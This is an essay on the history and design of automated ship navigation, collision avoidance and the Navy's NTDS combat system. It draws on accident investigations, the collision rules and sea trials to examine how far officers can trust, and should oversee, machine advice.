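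The ship also carried a Loran receiver, which showed the correct position after the grounding. The autopilot accepted only one receiver at a time and could not compare the two. Officers expected the receivers to differ by up to a mile in the open sea near Bermuda. An alarm set to sound at a difference of two miles would have gone off after about four hours of drift at half a knot. The chief officer testified that he compared the receivers himself at five and six o'clock on the second afternoon, and that they agreed to within about a mile. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the ship's position, which must by then have been about 14 miles off its track.

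The officers had other chances to notice the error. The captain asked three times whether the chief officer had seen the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The chief officer had found a radar target about where and when he expected the buoy, but glare kept him from seeing it, and he didn't tell the captain that he hadn't seen it. The target was presumably a different buoy, some 15 miles from the right one.

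After dark, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. Radio towers on Nantucket carried such red lights, which a ship in the traffic lanes would not normally see. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. He had not seen the next buoy but told the captain he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A lookout then reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the officer again did nothing. The depth alarm, normally set at 3 metres, was still at its harbour setting of zero.

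The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, the second officer's failure to act on the warnings, the cruise line's training and the design of the system. It was right to spread the blame, because a competent officer would have investigated the red lights and a competent designer would have connected the alarm and made the system compare the two receivers. The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator overseeing a faultless system might lose interest. It suggested automating the supervision as well, which could have worked here if the automatic supervisor had used the Loran position.

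### When the controls fail, or seem to

The Royal Majesty's engines and rudder followed the autopilot's commands, but the cruiser USS Yorktown lost control of its engines on 21 September 1997 off Cape Charles, Virginia. It was the test ship for the US Navy's Smart Ship programme, which used networked personal computers to reduce the crew. According to the Navy's explanation in Route Fifty's *Navy* (1998), the control system failed to show that a fuel valve was closed, and a petty officer trying to correct this entered a zero into a database. The computers then tried to divide by zero, the database overflowed, and every control console on the network crashed. The ship lay dead in the water for about two hours and 45 minutes.

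Navy officials called this human error. In Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998), Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer who serviced such systems for the fleet, blamed the design and the Windows NT operating system. He also said that the ship had to be towed in and needed two days of repairs. The Navy denied this, but both sides agreed that a single zero had disabled the network. People often mistype numbers, and a warship's control system has to keep working when they do. The system's own manufacturer said that a newer version would have prevented the overload, according to Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998). That makes it difficult to put most of the blame on the petty officer. It is less clear whether Windows NT contributed, because the zero caused its damage in the control software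 and its database.

On 21 August 2017 the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain believed they had lost steering, although it had not failed. The ship was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait. The crew controlled the steering and throttles by touchscreen and could transfer either one between bridge consoles. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* notes that this also made it possible to transfer a control by accident. While transferring the throttles to a second console, a sailor transferred the steering too. The helmsman found that his wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering.

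The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* concluded that steering was available at the other console throughout. The crew were using a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against this kind of accidental transfer. In the confusion the port and starboard throttles no longer matched, so the engines pushed the ship to one side, and a brief rudder movement from the emergency steering position at the stern added to the turn. The destroyer swung into the tanker's path, and ten sailors died.

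The touchscreens made the mistake easy to make and hard to notice, but someone had also chosen to rearrange the controls in heavy traffic. The NTSB found that this choice increased the risk of an accident, and the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* also lists it among the failures. Calculating position or rudder angle would not have shown the crew that they should wait for quieter water, but a written rule might have, had there been one.

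### False signals

The Royal Majesty lost its satellite signals because of a loose cable. Today a ship can also lose them to jamming, since they are so weak when they reach the sea that a stronger transmitter can drown them out. A jammed receiver can at least raise an alarm. Spoofing is worse, because the transmitter imitates the satellites, and the receiver calculates a false position and marks it as valid.

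Interference with satellite navigation was a regular hazard near several conflicts by 2025. That May, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea off Jeddah, and analysts of ship-tracking data suspected interference. In June the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided near the Strait of Hormuz amid widespread interference, but the United Arab Emirates' preliminary account blamed a navigational misjudgement aboard one of the ships. Neither case is as well established as the Royal Majesty's, where investigators could examine the broken connection and test the receiver. Tracking data can show that a ship was broadcasting false positions, but not what its officers were looking at.

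A check like the Royal Majesty's would catch a spoofer that suddenly moved the ship's apparent position by a mile, but it might miss one that moved it gradually. Whenever the autopilot's dead-reckoned position agreed with the receiver's to within 200 metres, the autopilot restarted its dead reckoning from the receiver's position. A false signal that drew the position away at half a knot would shift it by only about 15 metres a minute, so frequent comparisons would never find a gap of more than 200 metres. Near a coast, radar ranges to land, depth soundings or visual bearings could expose the error, because they don't depend on satellites.

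### Deciding which position to believe

If it has the correct position, a machine can steer a ship along a track better than most helmsmen, and it can run the engines with nobody in the engine room. To that extent, navigation turned out to be calculation, much as engineers in the 1960s expected. The judgement left to the officer is mostly about whether to trust the inputs.

Some of that can be automated as well. A computer can compare every source on board and raise an alarm when they disagree, which would have saved the Royal Majesty. Deciding which source is right is harder. A majority vote would have rejected the only correct position, from the Loran receiver, because the satellite receiver and the autopilot's dead reckoning agreed with each other. To prevent this, the designer must know that the two agreeing sources use the same measurements. The designers of the ship's autopilot did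 not know, because nobody had told them that the satellite receiver would switch to dead reckoning. An officer who saw red lights where he expected open sea could have detected the error without knowing this, as long as he was prepared to doubt the chart.

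## Contacts in peacetime: avoiding collisions with other ships

A ship's officers can avoid other ships even when they are miles wrong about their own position, because radar measures range and bearing from the ship itself. That makes avoiding collisions easier than navigating in one way, but it is harder in another because a ship, unlike a shoal, moves, and its officers may be about to turn.

### How close two ships will pass

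The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance two vessels will reach if neither changes course or speed. On a maneuvering board, an officer finds it by extending the line through the contact's marks and measuring how near the line comes to the centre. A computer needs two quantities, each with an east part and a north part. One is r, the other ship's position relative to "own ship", the sailors' name for the ship doing the calculation. The other is v, the other ship's velocity relative to own ship. After t hours the other ship will be at r + vt, so the square of the distance between the two will be

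r·r + 2t(r·v) + t²(v·v)

Here r·v means the two east parts multiplied together plus the two north parts multiplied together. The distance is smallest at the time T when this expression stops falling, which happens when its rate of change, 2(r·v) + 2T(v·v), equals zero. Solving for T gives

T = −(r·v) / (v·v)

and the CPA is |r + vT|, the length of r + vT. If T comes out negative, the ships are already moving apart.

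Suppose own ship steers north at 12 knots. Another ship, 8 miles off on a bearing of 045 degrees, steers west at 10 knots. It is 5.66 miles east and 5.66 miles north of own ship, so r = (5.66, 5.66). Subtracting own ship's velocity (0, 12) from the other ship's (−10, 0) gives v = (−10, −12). Then r·v = −124.5 and v·v = 244, so T is 0.51 hours, or about 31 minutes. By then the other ship will be at (0.56, −0.46) relative to own ship, 0.72 miles away.

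Small errors can change this answer considerably. If the other ship is steering 275 degrees instead of 270, the closest point of approach (CPA) falls to 0.44 miles, and at 283 degrees the ships collide. Errors of that size are easy to make. If an officer takes two radar bearings six minutes apart and reads the first as 046 instead of 045, the plot will show the other ship steering 275 at 11 knots and passing 0.15 miles away. If the officer reads it as 044, the plot will show the ship passing 1.3 miles away.

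An officer could not decide what to do from the figure of 0.72 miles alone, even if it were exact. That distance might be generous in a crowded strait, but most officers would want more in the open ocean. The officer also has to know which of the two ships should move, and which way.

### What the collision rules add

The 1972 COLREGs don't give a safe distance in miles. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times by sight, hearing and any other available means that suits the conditions. Under Rule 7, officers must assume a risk of collision when in doubt and be wary of conclusions drawn from scanty radar information. A compass bearing that hardly changes is a sign of danger. In the example, the bearing moves only from 045 to about 047½ in the first ten minutes, while the range drops from 8 miles to 5.4. An officer should treat that as a risk of collision, whatever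 the plot predicts.

Under Rule 15, when two power-driven vessels are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way and should avoid crossing ahead if it can. Own ship has the other on its starboard bow, so it must give way. If it keeps its course and speed, it won't hit the other ship, but it will cross 0.94 miles ahead of the other ship's bow, contrary to the rule.

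The natural action is to turn to starboard and pass behind the other ship. Under Rules 8 and 16, the turn should be early and large enough for the other ship to notice. The size of the turn also matters for safety. A turn of nine degrees to starboard would put the ships on an exact collision course, because it would use up the margin by which own ship was going to pass ahead. After an immediate turn of 30 degrees, the other ship would pass ahead with about 1.7 miles to spare.

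Under Rule 17, the other ship must meanwhile hold its course and speed so that own ship can predict where it will be. Its officers may act once it becomes apparent that own ship is not giving way as it should, and must act once own ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. The rule doesn't define either moment in miles or minutes.

Rule 2 leaves still more to judgement. Obeying the other rules doesn't excuse an officer for neglecting a precaution that ordinary good seamanship requires. In special circumstances, an officer may also have to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. For example, an officer may plan to pass behind the other ship, but if that ship's rudder jams and it starts swinging left, it may move into the water the officer planned to use. The officer might then have to turn to port and cross ahead of it after all.

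The crossing rule applies only while the ships are in sight of one another. In fog, Rule 19 gives neither ship the right to hold its course. Both must go at a safe speed, and a ship that detects another by radar alone must act in good time if the two are getting too close. It should generally avoid turning to port for a vessel ahead of it unless it is overtaking that vessel. To choose the right rule, a computer therefore has to know whether the ships can see each other, which it can't determine from the CPA calculation.

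### The Andrea Doria and the Stockholm

On the night of 25 July 1956, the Italian liner Andrea Doria was heading west towards New York in fog, and the Swedish liner Stockholm was heading east from the city. Both had working radar. According to VMSS's *Disaster at Sea*, the Stockholm's watch officer plotted the other ship's echo and updated the plot twice in the next few minutes. He believed the Andrea Doria was two to four degrees to the left of dead ahead, so he prepared to pass port to port. Aboard the Andrea Doria, the captain and several officers watched the Stockholm's echo without plotting it, as was usual on that bridge. The captain judged that the Stockholm was slightly to the right and planned to pass starboard to starboard.

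They could not both be right, but at 12 miles, two degrees off the bow is only 0.4 miles to one side, and a ship's bow swings by a degree or two even on a steady course. IMarEST's *SS Andrea Doria* explains that with the radars of 1956, officers had to plot the echo to see the direction of relative motion.

The officers on each ship then tried to widen a gap that only they believed was there. The Stockholm turned 20 degrees to starboard, according to Professional Mariner, and its officer then saw the other ship's green starboard light where he expected a red one. *The Sinking of Andrea Doria* describes how, shortly before 11.10 pm, the Andrea Doria turned hard left to outrun the Stockholm, whose officer was trying to slow down and reverse. The Stockholm's bow went about 30 feet into the other ship's side. Forty-six people died aboard the Andrea Doria and five aboard the Stockholm.

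The shipping lines settled out of court, so no judge ruled on the cause. The engineer John Carrothers, who began publishing on the case in 1959, argued that the Stockholm's officer thought his radar was on its 15-mile scale when it was on the 5-mile one. On that theory, according to PBS, the ship he took to be 12 miles away was only four miles off. PBS puts this sighting at about 11.05. The two ships were closing at about 40 knots and would have covered four miles in six minutes, so the timing fits. But VMSS puts the first sighting at about 10.40, when the ships must have been much farther apart. A wrong scale would explain why the officer acted late, but it is a weaker explanation for why the officers on the two ships disagreed about left and right, because changing the scale doesn't change an echo's bearing.

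The U.S. Coast Guard (1957) drew the lesson in its magazine the following January that a radar observation is of little further use unless the navigator repeats it several times and plots the results. That was good advice for the Andrea Doria's officers, but the Stockholm's officer had already done this. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Uneasy Lies Head Wears Crown* blamed tight schedules, which made liners go too fast in fog, and too much confidence in radar, a charge that applies to the officers of both ships.

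### "Radar-assisted" collisions

Sailors already had reason to be suspicious of radar. The US Navy officer Taussig (1949), in *Radar, Collisions, and the Rules of the Road*, wrote that the first enthusiasm for it had been followed by "some twenty collisions". Many merchant captains had never shared that enthusiasm. *Collision Avoidance at Sea in the Mid-20th Century* (2012), a former watchkeeper's recollection, describes captains who thought radar distracted officers from their proper work of standing on the open bridge wing and looking. The collision rules in force in 1956 did not mention radar. Governments added advice on it in the 1960 revision, which did not take effect until 1965.

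By then people were speaking of "radar-assisted collisions", and the English courts had seen a clear example. On the morning of 23 September 1961, the tanker British Aviator and the bulk carrier Crystal Jewel approached each other in dense fog in the English Channel. Vosper and Batchelor, of the National Maritime Museum Cornwall, reconstruct what happened. Each ship picked up the other on radar at about ten miles, half an hour before they would meet. The echoes showed that they would pass clear, starboard to starboard. Both crews then manoeuvred based on poor radar observations and put the ships on a collision course. The tanker's bow went 20 feet into the Crystal Jewel's bridge and accommodation, breaking both of the captain's legs and killing his 14-year-old daughter.

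The crews could see only 300 to 400 feet. The ships were closing at ten miles in half an hour, which is 20 knots or about 34 feet a second, so the crews had roughly ten seconds after sighting each other.

Vosper and Batchelor call this collision the first radar-assisted one, which can't be right given Taussig's count and the Andrea Doria collision. An inquiry suspended both captains for a year. In 1964 a judge put three fifths of the blame on the British Aviator, but in 1965 the Court of Appeal divided it equally, saving the tanker's owners £60,000. Lord Justice Willmer said that radar misused in this way "becomes a positive source of danger".

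Radar plotting can turn a safe passing into a collision because it assumes that the other ship keeps a steady course and speed. The velocity an officer calculates from a plot is an average over the minutes between marks. If the other ship turns during that time, the plot mixes its old and new courses and gives a course it never steered. The officer may respond with a small turn, which makes the other ship's plot inaccurate too. Each officer can keep reacting to what the other was doing several minutes earlier.

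The U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes Notebook and Progress* reprinted an analysis of 16 well-known fog collisions. Both ships had been using radar in 11 of them, and one ship had in the other five. Radar did not prevent these collisions, but the analysis can't show that radar caused them, because the author chose well-documented cases and nobody was counting the ships that had used radar and passed safely.

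### Plotting without a pencil

In 1969 the cargo liner Taimyr, whose computer also handled navigation, received the first automatic radar plotting aid on the market. Such an aid tracks echoes that the officer selects or that it detects itself, and calculates each ship's course, speed, closest point of approach (CPA) and time to CPA. It sounds an alarm if a contact will pass closer than a limit the officer sets. On later sets the officer can also enter a trial manoeuvre and see how all the CPAs would change before making it.

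Computer plotting removed several of the errors behind the earlier collisions. The computer plots every contact, including those that the Andrea Doria's officers would only have watched. It doesn't mix up range scales, and it smooths out a one-degree error by averaging many radar sweeps. Because of this averaging, the computer still takes a few minutes to detect that another ship has turned. During that time the display shows a precise but outdated CPA.

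In March 1977 President Jimmy Carter proposed that all oil tankers above 20,000 deadweight tons calling at American ports should carry collision-avoidance equipment. Navigators had been arguing about these radars for years, and they disagreed about the proposal. Automatic plotting has since become so cheap that small yachts carry it. Officers have kept their authority, since the machine only calculates and warns.

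### How a computer chooses a manoeuvre

A crewless ship needs a program that also makes the turn. In one common design, the program lists possible courses and speeds, predicts the result of each, scores them and picks the best. Here are the results for some options in the crossing example, assuming own ship acts at once and the other ship holds its course.

| Own ship's action | CPA in miles | Which ship crosses ahead |
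|---|---|---|
| Keeps course and speed | 0.7 | Own ship |
| Slows from 12 knots to 10 | 0 | They collide |
| Turns 30 degrees to port | 3.2 | Own ship |
| Turns 30 degrees to starboard | 1.7 | The other ship |
| Turns 60 degrees to starboard | 3.8 | The other ship |

A program that scored distance alone would prefer a turn of 30 degrees to port over one of 30 degrees to starboard. The COLREGs favour starboard, and the table doesn't show why, because it assumes that the other ship does nothing. Suppose the other ship's officers lose patience and turn 30 degrees to starboard. The CPA then shrinks from 3.2 miles to 2.6 if own ship has turned to port, but doubles to 3.4 if it has turned to starboard. The rule works because it leads two crews who can't consult each other to make turns that both increase the passing distance.

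Designers therefore include the rules in the score. A simple version is

cost = a × collision risk + b × rule-breaking + c × delay

and the program chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest cost. It repeats the calculation every few seconds as the contacts move. If two options have nearly equal costs, it may switch back and forth between them and produce just the string of small turns that confuses other ships, so designers often add a cost for changing the plan. The numbers a, b and c settle how much delay is worth how much risk, so the engineer who sets them makes that choice in advance.

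The program also has to know what kind of vessel it has met. A power-driven ship must normally keep clear of sailing vessels, boats fishing with nets, and ships that have lost control or are restricted by their work. These vessels identify themselves by lights at night, by shapes hoisted in daytime and by sound signals in fog, but radar shows them all only as echoes. Cameras can help with lights and shapes, but The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports that most autonomous navigation systems still can't evaluate sounds or VHF radio calls from other ships. A watch officer who could do neither would not be keeping the proper lookout that Rule 5 requires.

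### Trials and accidents

According to The Maritime Executive, the container ship Zhi Fei completed the first fully autonomous end-to-end container voyage. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* describes successful trials of a small but growing number of crewless or remotely run ships.

A successful voyage shows that a system can make the trip, but it is weak evidence that the system can avoid collisions, because these are rare even with people on the bridge. If a ship got through 100 encounters without trouble, its true failure rate could still be as high as three in every hundred, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That rate would be unacceptable in an officer. Many of those encounters may also have tested the system very little, because the other ship's crew may have kept clear. A persuasive trial would report how many times the system had to give way,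 how often a person stepped in, and how close the ships came.

Some of the US Navy's trials of small drone boats have failed conspicuously. The Reuters reporter David Jeans revealed that one boat stalled during a test off California in July 2025. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat ran into the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat approached at high speed and seemed to continue on its course afterwards.

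In a separate test some weeks earlier, a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical care. Taiwan News, which carried the Reuters report, cites one anonymous person who attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both companies declined to comment, while a Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters that the tests were part of a "competitive and iterative approach", as The Independent reports.

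Neither accident is much evidence of how well a program chooses between port and starboard. Any lookout would have seen the stationary boat, which was in clear view, and avoiding it was about as simple as a COLREGs problem can be. The failure was apparently in the link between the software and the boat, or between the boats and the people running the test. It isn't known whether the moving boat was running any collision-avoidance program at the time, and accidents during development can't give a failure rate for finished vessels. They do show that choosing the right manoeuvre doesn't prevent a collision if the engine doesn't respond to the command.

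### The international code of 2026

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body that regulates shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely run ships. The text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code covers cargo ships and excludes warships, so it doesn't apply to the Navy's drone boats. It took effect on 1 July 2026, but governments don't have to apply it.

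According to MarineLink, IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary code, draft a binding one in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The Maritime Executive seems to have confused the drafting date with the date of entry into force when it reported that the code could become mandatory as early as 2028.

Under the code, every ship has a human master who is responsible for it at all times, however much of the work the machine does. The master may be ashore in a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anybody else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one in charge at any moment. Each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The master must check and approve a voyage plan, and any change to it, before the navigation system can use it.

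The code is less clear about how much the computer may do alone when it meets another ship. Under the code, the system should have a means of avoiding collisions in line with the COLREGs and should follow the planned route within set limits. If conditions call for leaving the plan, the system must alert the master. The natural reading is that the computer may make an ordinary avoiding turn without permission if it stays within those limits. The computer would then have the third or fourth degree of delegation for the turn, but only the second for the route.

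For the lookout, the code requires the system to continuously monitor "all information necessary for safe navigation" and to predict how the situation will develop. Remote operators may keep the watch from ashore, but they must be at least as qualified as officers at sea. The ship must still obey the COLREGs, including the duty to keep a lookout by hearing. But the code sets no test of whether a system can recognise a fog signal or understand a radio call. A government approving such a ship this year would have to decide for itself whether microphones relaying sound to an operator ashore are good enough.

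The code also requires a simple override that works immediately and is independent of the system it controls. If the ship can no longer operate within the conditions it was designed for, it must go into a fallback state planned in advance. Operators must have "ample time" to understand what is happening and take control. In the crossing example, an operator alerted when the other ship is 8 miles away has about half an hour, while one alerted at a mile has less than four minutes.

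## Military contacts: the Naval Tactical Data System and the captains who distrusted it

A merchant officer who detects another ship 8 miles away may have half an hour to decide what to do, but an aircraft at 600 knots covers that distance in 48 seconds. The British and American exercises of 1948 and 1950 had shown that crews using grease pencils and voice radio could not keep up with massed jet attacks. The US Navy responded with the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS), which used computers to plot contacts, rank attackers and propose weapons to use against them. Some captains did not want the system at all.

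The Navy had known about the plotting problem since the end of the war. Boslaugh recounts that in October 1945 its chief, Admiral Ernest King, complained that the display of radar information was "slow, complicated and incomplete" and that crews could handle only a few raids at once. Engineers first tried analog machines, which broke down too often because they had so many moving parts or vacuum tubes. *Case Study of the Development of the Naval Tactical Data System* (Graf, 1964) describes two other unsuccessful approaches. The US Navy bought and tested a British analog display, which became unwieldy as its designers raised the number of targets it could follow. A University of Illinois scheme would have put all the computers on one "master ship" that did the computing for the rest. The Navy rejected it because the other ships could not have worked alone, and required NTDS to be able to run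 on a single ship.

The Navy's leaders wanted the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) in five years instead of the usual thirteen because exercises had shown how vulnerable the fleet was. They kept the results Top Secret so that the Soviet Union would not learn of this weakness. Many of the officers who argued against NTDS had therefore never seen the results, which were the best argument for it.

### Following one contact through the system

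Suppose an aircraft is flying towards a carrier and its escorts. A tracking operator on one of the frigates sees it as a blip on a radar console, marks the blip and presses a button, which enters its position in the computer and starts a track. After the operator marks it again on later sweeps, the computer works out the aircraft's course and speed and draws a symbol for it on the scope, so nobody has to call out a bearing or write backwards on plastic.

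Operators were still entering tracks by hand in the late 1960s, and the computer did not find aircraft for itself, according to Boslaugh in *The Naval Tactical Data System in Combat*. Graf writes that converters let radar and sonar information enter the computer directly, which can suggest otherwise. Boslaugh is the more reliable source on this point because he worked on the equipment that connected NTDS to the rest of the ship.

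The frigate's computer then sends the track by radio to the other ships' computers, and the symbol appears on their scopes too. This data link nearly lost its backing in 1958, when Lord Mountbatten, a British admiral and signals specialist, watched an early test. Boslaugh's *Testing the Naval Tactical Data System* describes how the test worked. A device aboard a research ship received each message, swapped its ones and zeros, and sent it back. A computer ashore added the two versions together, so a perfect exchange printed as all ones. Mountbatten saw far too many zeros and concluded that the American design was flawed. That night three officers went through the printouts and found the extra errors in only two of the thirty bit positions, probably because two components aboard the ship were out of tune. The link had been working badly, but not because of its design, which the British and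 Canadian navies later adopted.

With the track in its memory, the computer can carry out threat evaluation and weapon assignment (TEWA), which means ranking contacts by danger and proposing which weapon should engage each. In a simple invented example, aircraft A is 60 miles from the carrier and closing at 600 knots, so it will arrive in six minutes. Aircraft B is 30 miles away and closing at 200 knots, so it will take nine. A program that ranks contacts by arrival time puts A first, although B is closer.

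The program then searches for available weapons. A frigate beside the carrier has Terrier missiles, which reach about 20 miles. B will come within range in three minutes and A in four, which leaves two minutes to stop A. A fighter patrolling 40 miles out on A's side could meet A in about a minute by flying straight at it at 600 knots. The program therefore proposes the fighter for A and a missile for B.

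Now suppose that B carries a missile it can release 25 miles from the carrier. B will reach that point in a minute and a half, so the defenders should deal with it first and cannot wait for it to enter Terrier range. The arithmetic is no harder than before, but the program will handle B correctly only if somebody has written a rule about release distances and somebody or something has recognised what B is carrying. According to Graf, the computer can do TEWA as long as people can set out strict rules for it and store them in the machine.

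NTDS proposed targets and weapons, and an officer at a console decided whether to follow each proposal. In the first NTDS ships, an order to fire a missile then went through the older analog weapons direction system, where the engagement controller, a sailor or officer, loaded the launcher and pressed the firing key. NTDS therefore had the second degree of delegation for choosing targets and weapons, but it could not fire a missile itself.

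### The captains' objection

In 1962 several officers due to command the Navy's new guided-missile frigates learned that their ships would carry the Naval Tactical Data System, and went to the project office to complain. According to Boslaugh, who worked for the project, they said that no damned computer was going to tell them what to do, and certainly none was going to fire their nuclear-tipped missiles. They said they would take their ships to sea but would not switch the system on.

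The project's officers replied that NTDS was an aid to the captains' judgement and "would never, on its own, fire their weapons". They chose not to mention that a captain who refused to use the system would probably lose his command and might face a court martial.

The reply was true and dealt with the concern about missiles, but it was less convincing on the concern about being told what to do. A captain who could see the whole air battle on a plastic sheet, and knew the people drawing it, could ask where a track had come from. With NTDS, he would be choosing among options that a program had selected, using tracks that might have come from another ship's computer. He could still refuse the advice, but in an attack he would have very little time to find out whether it was wrong. He was also not free to leave the machine off, although calling it an aid to judgement suggested that he was.

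The Pacific Fleet staff had more practical doubts. In May 1961 they had heard that NTDS had too many parts to run for more than a few minutes, that ships with it could not work with ships without it, and that a combat information center would be helpless when the system failed. Boslaugh's *Moving the Firing Key to NTDS* describes how Commander Joseph Stoutenburgh flew to Hawaii to answer them. He said that the test equipment ashore rarely failed and that technicians could usually repair it in about 15 minutes. The consoles would work as ordinary radar displays without a computer, and the ships would keep their voice radios and plotting boards. When the staff pressed him for his own worries, he said that their big ships stood no chance against a massed Soviet air attack, and asked whether the staff planned to keep those ships tied up until NTDS arrived. A member of the staff then asked when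 the big ships would get it.

That story comes from a letter Stoutenburgh wrote to Boslaugh in 1988, and it sounds as if it had been told many times. Boslaugh also writes that 95 per cent of senior naval officers were "adamantly opposed" to the system, which reads more like an impression than a count. But the project's founders certainly acted as if they expected opposition. They believed that officers usually came to accept the system once they understood what it did and, above all, what it did not do. Boslaugh reports in *Building the U.S. Navy's First Seagoing Digital System* that they arranged for 77 seagoing officers and about as many enlisted sailors to help test it at the Navy Electronics Laboratory in San Diego. This also let the programmers work alongside people with CIC experience, whom they needed for other reasons.

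### Six months at sea

The system had already caused trouble ashore. Pressing two buttons at once on a console, or certain buttons in a certain order, could stop the program. Sailors called these "coffee break combinations" because they could drink coffee while the programmers looked for the fault. By the summer of 1961 the programmers had a new version running well on land and saw no reason for it to do worse on a ship.

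The sea trial ran from October 1961 to 1 April 1962, with three computers in the aircraft carrier Oriskany and two each in the frigates King and Mahan. The testers planned to start with a few attacking aircraft and build up to as many as 20 groups from many directions and heights at once. They would count how many attackers the crews detected, tracked and engaged, and compare the results with those of manual teams in earlier exercises. They couldn't record what was happening inside the computers because the recording program would have taken memory the ships needed for fighting. Instead they took notes, talked into voice recorders, and taped the data link at a station ashore. Precision radars on the California coast supplied the true positions of ships and aircraft for comparison.

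The programs worked with a few simulated tracks but began to fail as the load rose and the crews switched on other equipment. They failed more often when sailors deliberately made the kinds of mistakes tired operators make. Programmers in San Diego worked through each night on the day's faults, and in the morning aircraft flew new program tapes out to the Oriskany.

Once the air attacks began, the scopes sometimes showed more aircraft than were flying. The extra tracks multiplied as the day went on, so Captain Edward Svendsen, who ran the technical part of the trial, suspected that the ships had their own positions wrong. Each ship estimated its position by dead reckoning, and the error grew as it sailed. If the frigate's computer put it 20 miles due east of the carrier, but the carrier's radar showed it 18 miles east and 1 mile north, every aircraft the frigate reported would appear on the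 carrier's scopes 2 miles too far east and 1 mile too far south. The carrier's operator would see a radar blip with no symbol on it, take it for a new aircraft and start another track. With three ships, one aircraft could have three tracks.

The programmers' solution, which the project named "gridlock", relied on radar measuring the distance between two ships far more accurately than either could fix its position at sea. One ship served as the master. The others compared their calculated positions with their radar positions relative to the master, and the computer corrected their reports by the difference. In the example, it would shift everything the frigate sent 2 miles west and 1 mile north. Operators could do this in seconds, and the false tracks disappeared. The master's own calculated position might still be miles off, and then every ship would share its error. That would be dangerous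 near a shoal, but it hardly matters to ships trying to shoot down the same aircraft.

Towards the end of the trial, the programs were running for three or four hours at a time. One common cause of failure was that the computer ran out of room for new tracks, because supervisors had missed some of the tracks they were supposed to delete when aircraft left the area. The testers recommended that the program delete old tracks itself.

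Another fault stopped the Oriskany's whole system every few days, several times in the middle of a mass attack. After weeks of searching, the programmers found one wrong instruction in a part of the program that rarely ran. The instruction set one computer's clock to zero, which stopped that computer and then the other two. Extra computers had protected the ship well against broken components but not against this mistake, because all three depended on the same program and the failure spread from one to the next.

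### Good machines and bad programs

The testers reported that the programs failed at least once a day, and sometimes three or four times. The computers themselves averaged 1,500 hours between failures, against a goal of 200, and equipment failure never put any ship's system out of action. The 1,500-hour figure looks sound. Over eight months, 25 of the 26,670 circuit cards in the seven computers failed. If the crews hardly ever switched the machines off, that is about one failure every 1,600 hours of running.

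The NTDS program failed every four hours on average, a serious problem for officers in a warship's combat information center. If the failures had come at random, a half-hour attack would have had about a one-in-eight chance of including one. The real chance was probably higher, because heavy loads brought out the faults. Lieutenant Commander Chandler Swallow, who ran the operational evaluation, nevertheless reported that NTDS worked about ten times faster and more accurately than manual teams, and that no attack had overwhelmed it except when the program failed.

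Swallow proposed provisional approval because he thought the programs needed time more than money. His admiral agreed, but said he would have had to reject the system if the equipment had performed as badly as the programs. Treating programs and equipment differently made some sense, since correcting a program once corrects it in every ship that runs it. Programmers went with the three ships to the western Pacific in June 1962, and the ships returned that December with much better programs. The Navy approved NTDS for full service in March 1963.

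The evidence for the trial has some weaknesses. Swallow and the admiral who first commanded the testing force had both worked on NTDS in the office that sponsored it. Boslaugh admits that this looks like a conflict of interest, but he takes it as a sign of how much the Navy's leaders wanted to find and fix the faults. In March 1962, while the trial was still running, those leaders told the Bureau of Ships to start planning equipment for 17 ships, so a flat rejection would have been very awkward. Boslaugh relies on a letter Swallow wrote in 1994 for the verdict that NTDS was ten times better, and he gives none of the scores behind it. The heaviest planned attacks had only 20 groups, and the British manual teams had broken down in 1948 only when there were more than that.

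Graf's study appeared less than two years after the trial, so it doesn't depend on what people remembered in old age. It confirms the ships, the dates and the testing force, and Graf calls the development a success that met its first requirements within a tight budget and schedule. But Graf's subject was how the project used its scientists and engineers, and the interviews were mostly with people who had built the system. Boslaugh also cites Graf often, so where the two agree, Boslaugh may be relying on Graf. Boslaugh's account is most trustworthy where it embarrasses the project, because he had worked on it and had little reason to exaggerate how often its programs failed.

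In 1962 the captains objected to taking advice from a machine. They could also have objected that the machine stopped working every day, but Boslaugh doesn't say whether they knew.

### An answer that came too quickly

Senior officers who visited the ships during the trial tried TEWA at a console. Most were uneasy and said they would be giving up their judgement and freedom of decision to a machine. Swallow came to think they were really bothered by its speed. The recommendation was on the screen by the time they had taken a finger off the button, and they would have been happier if the computer had "chewed on the data a while" first. He had to keep reminding them that it was giving recommendations, not orders.

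If Swallow was right, the officers were judging the machine as they would judge a lieutenant, who probably hasn't thought about a hard question if he answers it instantly. But a computer that executes 100,000 instructions a second can compare every weapon with every target before anyone notices a delay. Making it wait ten seconds would not improve the answer, so by that reasoning its speed should not have worried them.

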